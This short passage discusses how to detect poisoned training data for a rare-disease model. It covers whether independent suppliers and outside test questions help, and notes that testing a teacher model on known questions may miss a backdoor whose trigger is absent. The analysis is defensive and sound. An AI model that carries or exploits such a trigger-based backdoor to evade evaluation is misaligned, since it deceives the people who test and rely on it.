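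Splitting the rare-disease data into two datasets would not help, since both could carry the same poison. Buying data from a second company helps only if that company is independent of the first, because one company selling under two names can fake agreement between the datasets. If there is no second supplier, the learner needs outside evidence, such as medical questions with known answers. Testing the rare-disease teacher on these questions would show whether it has learned the skill, but would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the questions.
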